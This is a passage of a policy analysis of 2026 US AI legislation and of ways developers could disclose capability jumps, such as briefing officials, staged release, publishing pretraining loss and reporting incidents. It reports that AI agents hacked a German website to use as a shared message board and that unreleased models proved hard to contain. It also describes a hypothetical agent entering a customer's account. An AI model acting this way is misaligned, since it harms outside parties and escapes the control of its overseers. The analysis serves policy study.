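| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Government must approve a model before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a striking change in what politicians will accept.

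They rate SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model to itself. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require people to oversee AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for harm their models caused to others that nobody intended. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its rules would take effect 18 months after signing, which would be September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027.

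Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. That is a fair description of how the administration handled GPT-5.6, but no statute or published rule required companies to get approval. Congress had enacted none of the three bills, and SAFE was still a discussion draft. The laws in place were state laws, including the transparency and incident reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

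The bills' prospects improved when Democrats won the November midterm elections, which will give them control of Congress from January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, however, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, so the result is not evidence that Mythos or the agent incidents made Americans want stricter rules.

### A delayed shock or repeated incidents?

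The shock of Mythos may have had a delayed effect, because officials needed time to turn alarm into rules. Or repeated incidents may have led to rules that a single announcement could not have produced. The dates and contents of the measures help to decide between these explanations.

| Measure | Days after 7 April | Legal force | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 56 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Models with strong hacking ability | No end date |
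| Export-control directive | 66 | Binding order under existing law | Foreign users of two models, in effect all users | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 restrictions | 79 | Request | One model | About two weeks |
| Deadline for hiring auditors | About 240 | Unclear | Frontier developers | No end date announced |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | About 240 | Proposed statutes | Frontier developers | Not enacted |

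The first three measures fit the shock explanation better. Officials adopted them by the end of June, before agent incidents had become a major public issue. The order and the GPT-5.6 request were responses to the kind of security worries Mythos had raised. Officials may have known about some incidents privately, but Australian officials did not hear about the Medicare breach until September. The response also came fairly quickly, with the draft order ready for signature in just over six weeks.

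The autumn measures look more like a response to incidents. The Force told companies to report them, and SAFE would make developers pay for harm their models caused unprompted. Neither measure would do much to stop a criminal from using a model to break into a bank. Legislators tend to write rules for the problems they have in mind, and by autumn those included agents misbehaving without being told to.

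Congress was already drafting bills in June, which gives some support to the delayed-shock reading. On that reading, Mythos was a focusing event that made AI safety a subject for legislation, and the incidents may only have made the drafts tougher. The employees' statement in July and the change in the balance of power in Congress make the causes harder to separate.

The two readings can also both be true, because strict bills may require both the shock and the later incidents. Suppose legislators propose such bills once concern reaches 10 points. Mythos adds 7 points in April, and concern fades by one point a month, to 4 in July. Incidents then add 3 points a month from July to September while the fading continues, so concern reaches 7, 9 and then 11, and the strict bills appear in September. Without Mythos, the same incidents would have raised concern only to 7 by September, and Mythos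 alone would not have raised it above 7.

Public opinion probably changed less than politicians' willingness to act on it. Most Republican voters in the May poll wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, while Trump was refusing to sign even a voluntary scheme. The incidents and resignations gave politicians more reasons to do what many voters already wanted.

The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are harder to explain by surprise. The government imposed them before launch, when the public had not yet seen the model and officials already knew from Mythos what such models could do. Mythos may have prompted the government to start controlling access, but after that the government no longer needed to be surprised by a model, or to see the public surprised, before restricting it.

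## How developers could disclose a jump in capability

After June 2026, American developers no longer had full control over when they released a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". But developers still largely decide when to tell outsiders what a new model can do, and they can tell them long before any release.

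### What disclosure is for

A developer might want disclosure to keep people safe, to produce good rules or to keep regulation light. Suppose it finds that its new model can imitate anyone's voice in a live telephone call well enough to pass banks' identity checks. To protect customers, it would tell only the banks until they had changed their checks. To get good rules, it would tell legislators while they were still drafting, in enough detail that word might reach criminals. To keep regulation light, it might wait until the legislature was in recess.

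Public statements don't always show which aim a company has. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements on regulation by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules".

The three positions on surprise lead to different advice. If surprise makes regulation harsher, the developer should spread the news over several small announcements and help draft a workable rule beforehand, so that officials have an alternative to a ban. If the technology and trust in its makers matter more than surprise, the timetable is less important than whether people can control the model, what they gain from it and whether the company has hidden anything. If gradual exposure makes people accept too much, small announcements add to the problem, and the developer should say plainly what its model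 can now do, such as pass a bank's voice check, rather than just publish a slowly rising test score. None of the three positions gives a developer a good reason to hide a jump in capability.

### Briefing governments first

A briefing lets officials test a model, ask what it can't do and prepare a response before reporters call, as officials could before the synthetic cell became news. The June 2026 order created a formal way to do this in the United States.

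Briefing officials early reduces the developer's independence somewhat, because they can also object early. It can also leave other countries out. If the voice model's maker briefs only US officials, the finance minister of Australia or Germany will be as surprised as everyone else, and may be angrier to learn that the Americans already knew.

Briefings work badly if the officials receiving them lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to an office of the White House. Political staff who see a company's secrets could use them to favour a rival, or keep an awkward finding quiet. A developer can reduce that risk by also briefing legislators from both parties and at least one foreign institute, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

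### Releasing the model in stages

In a staged release, such as GPT-5.6's, a few users try the model first, and the developer fixes the problems they find before giving more people access. The developer loses sales in the meantime, and early users get an advantage over everyone else.

Small stages are also poor at finding rare failures. Suppose the voice model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 calls. If fifty partners make 1,000 calls each, they have only about a 39% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). A million customers making one call each would together see it about ten times on average. Partners may also use the model more carefully than the public will, so a first stage with no failures is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

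Rivals can make a staged release pointless by releasing something equivalent, as happened with GPT-2. A staged release can also still be sudden for the public. If every partner signs a confidentiality agreement, ordinary people learn nothing until the last stage.

### Publishing internal progress

Regular figures on progress inside a company could show outsiders that a jump is coming before anyone has a product to try. In November 2026 OpenAI chose pretraining loss as its main figure. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first of these stages:

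loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between. A model that always gives the actual next piece a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

Pachocki argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's in reply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the idea of "common limits", under which each company would promise not to pass a certain level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

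Soon after OpenAI published its pretraining loss figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity grew from 2% to 14%. The faster trend began in February, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until late November, so outsiders learned of it nine months late. Quarterly publication might have revealed it by the summer, although a few data points would not be enough to establish a trend.

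Rivals can read the figures too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thanked OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Loss would be a poor measure on its own. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model could learn to fool banks during that stage of training without changing the published figure. OpenAI also tested its models on its own code, and if each company uses private text, nobody can compare their loss curves directly. Because such figures mean little to most legislators, a developer would also have to publish plain descriptions of new abilities.

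Companies might also leave out the most important evidence. When Anthropic redacted much of the research METR had seen, METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. A company gives up little by agreeing to such a clause, which keeps readers from mistaking a partial account for a complete one.

Published progress can also serve as advertising. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The estimate may well be right, but an investor could read it as a reason to buy and a regulator as a warning. A company's figures are more believable if it publishes them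 on fixed dates, whether or not they are flattering, than if it chooses when to release them.

### Reporting incidents promptly

Prompt reporting removes one of Australians' grievances over the Medicare breach, the delay. OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident, in which some of its agents hacked a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a 4 September Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago but kept it under wraps".

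One delay came before the company's officials learned what its agents had done, and another came before the public did. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery shortens only the second delay. It may lengthen the first, since a company can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Outside inspectors could help shorten both. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and to have them report incidents.

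Prompt reporting exposes a developer to lawsuits and bad headlines, and may make it look more dangerous for a while than rivals that don't report. Officials can also receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones.

### Announcing a capability together with a defence

People feel less helpless about a danger when they can act against it. A developer can therefore wait to announce a capability until those at risk have a defence. Anthropic tried to do this with Mythos by giving it first to organisations that could repair their software. The voice model's maker would tell the banks first and announce the model once they had stopped relying on voices to verify identity.

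Some defences take much longer to prepare than an announcement does. Hashim and colleagues reported that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank can switch off a voice check in weeks, but replacing the encryption in every device that uses it takes years. A developer can't sensibly keep a discovery secret for that long, and rivals might make the same discovery in the meantime.

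This option fails where no defence exists. For example, if a model is unusually good at persuading people, there is no software flaw for a company to repair. Announcing a weak defence would be worse than announcing none, because people might become less cautious.

### Models that stay inside the company

A public release forces some disclosure, because customers try the product and talk about it. If companies stop releasing their best models, the public's idea of AI stays the same while the models keep improving. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have debated withholding them. Axios reported in November that both companies had found unreleased models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

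The size of the surprise is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the time since the last disclosure. If a company's models improve by one point a month and it discloses progress every three months, the public sees steps of three points. If it says nothing for eighteen months and an employee then talks to a newspaper, the public sees a step of eighteen points. If the models also do enough of the research to double the pace, the step is thirty-six points. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that such a speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards.

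The capability would also be hard to keep secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees may use an internal model, and an internal agent can break into an outsider's computer just as a released one can. If one did, the public might first learn about the capability from the victim.

A company can keep a model off the market without hiding that it exists, as Anthropic did with the model behind the Riemann hypothesis proof. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell could say so, describe what the model can do and let outside evaluators check the description.

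### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on its risks. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

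Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, so a website hack that hurt nobody might not qualify. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count if the deception makes catastrophe materially more likely.

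*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains why the law mainly requires companies to disclose information. Officials may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so California makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. However, the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Officials therefore get gradual exposure to what happens inside the companies, but the public has to rely on summaries and leaks.

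New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must send a first report within two days of a model seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and fifteen days of other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They are also expected to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the AI Act's duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not apply to a model used only inside an American company.

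The size threshold leaves another gap. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that covers only models above that threshold would exclude them, though the EU's lower threshold would cover more of them.

Several proposals would extend these duties. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose to federal officials whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came as Jay Clayton's task force was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

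The group's blueprint sets deadlines for a similar duty. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter and report any material change within four business days, and the government would publish a combined summary once a year. The blueprint covers internal use as well as release. It also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, but the regulator would have to adjust it as training becomes more efficient.

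According to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), a September Senate proposal would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. That month, six companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

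### One jump on two timetables

The voice model example shows how these options fit together and where they conflict. Suppose banks need six weeks to replace their voice checks once they know about the problem. In week 5, one of the developer's agents accidentally gets into a real customer's account during a test.

| Week | One big announcement | Disclosure in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers discover what the model can do | Testers discover what the model can do |
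| 1 | Only employees know | Company briefs its own government and a foreign AI institute |
| 3 | Only employees know | Banks' security teams learn in confidence and start replacing voice checks |
| 5 | Company keeps the accident quiet | Company tells the customer, the bank and the regulator within three days |
| 9 | Only employees know | Banks finish; company tells the public about the capability, the accident and its own timetable |
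| 10–15 | Company announces and releases the model in week 12 | Regulator hears objections and decides whether the company may sell the model |
| 16 | Banks are still replacing their checks | If the regulator agrees, selected customers get a version that can't imitate real people |
| 18 | Banks finish | First customers continue testing |
| 24 | Journalists discover the accident from week 5 | Wider release, if the first stage went well |

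Disclosure in steps lets banks remove the vulnerable checks before most criminals hear about the weakness. After one big announcement, criminals and banks would learn about it on the same day, and customers would be exposed for six weeks. Disclosure in steps also gives the regulator a chance to say no before the company has any customers. However, the company waits at least four more weeks for its first sale and twelve more for a wide release.

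The public gains less than the table may suggest, because under the plan with steps ordinary people learn about the model only three weeks earlier, and still all at once. The company could soften this by warning everyone in week 1 that a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling, without naming the checks that fail. In week 5 it also has to choose between reporting the accident promptly and keeping defences safe, because publishing the accident would tell criminals what to try.

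Leaks are the main danger to the plan with steps. If 200 people at the banks know the secret, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any week, the chance of a leak within six weeks is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70). The company therefore needs a truthful statement ready from the day it tells the banks. A leak in week 5 would still be a shock, but officials could explain what the banks were doing about it. If the news leaked under the other plan, the company would have to admit that it had told nobody.

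### Is managing the pace manipulation?

A developer that times its news to keep people calm treats their alarm as a nuisance, when it may be a sound judgement about the technology. People who learn of a danger a little at a time may never get the chance to react to all of it. This objection is strongest if gradual exposure makes people accept too much, because the developer would then be using a known weakness in human judgement to get milder rules.

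One test of a disclosure plan is whether it would still work if the company published its reasons. The maker of the voice model could announce in week 9 that it had waited until customers were safe, and most people would probably accept that. It could hardly announce that it had waited for the legislature's summer break, or had split the news into pieces too small for anyone to notice. A delay can fail this test even if everything the company says is true.

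The test also applies to warnings, because a company could exaggerate a danger to impress investors or to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Defenders of timed disclosure reply that a developer has to choose some date, that no date is neutral and that secrecy is worse. People who learn of a technology in stages can at least object before the last stage, but they can't object to capabilities they don't know about. ARI and its allies told the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what companies' unreleased models could do.

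The reply is right about secrecy, but that doesn't mean the company should choose the disclosure date. ARI and its allies complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A legal deadline, such as four business days after a material change, would make it harder for companies to wait for a quiet news week. The law could still allow a delay while banks repair a weakness, as long as someone outside the company approves the delay and sets its end date.
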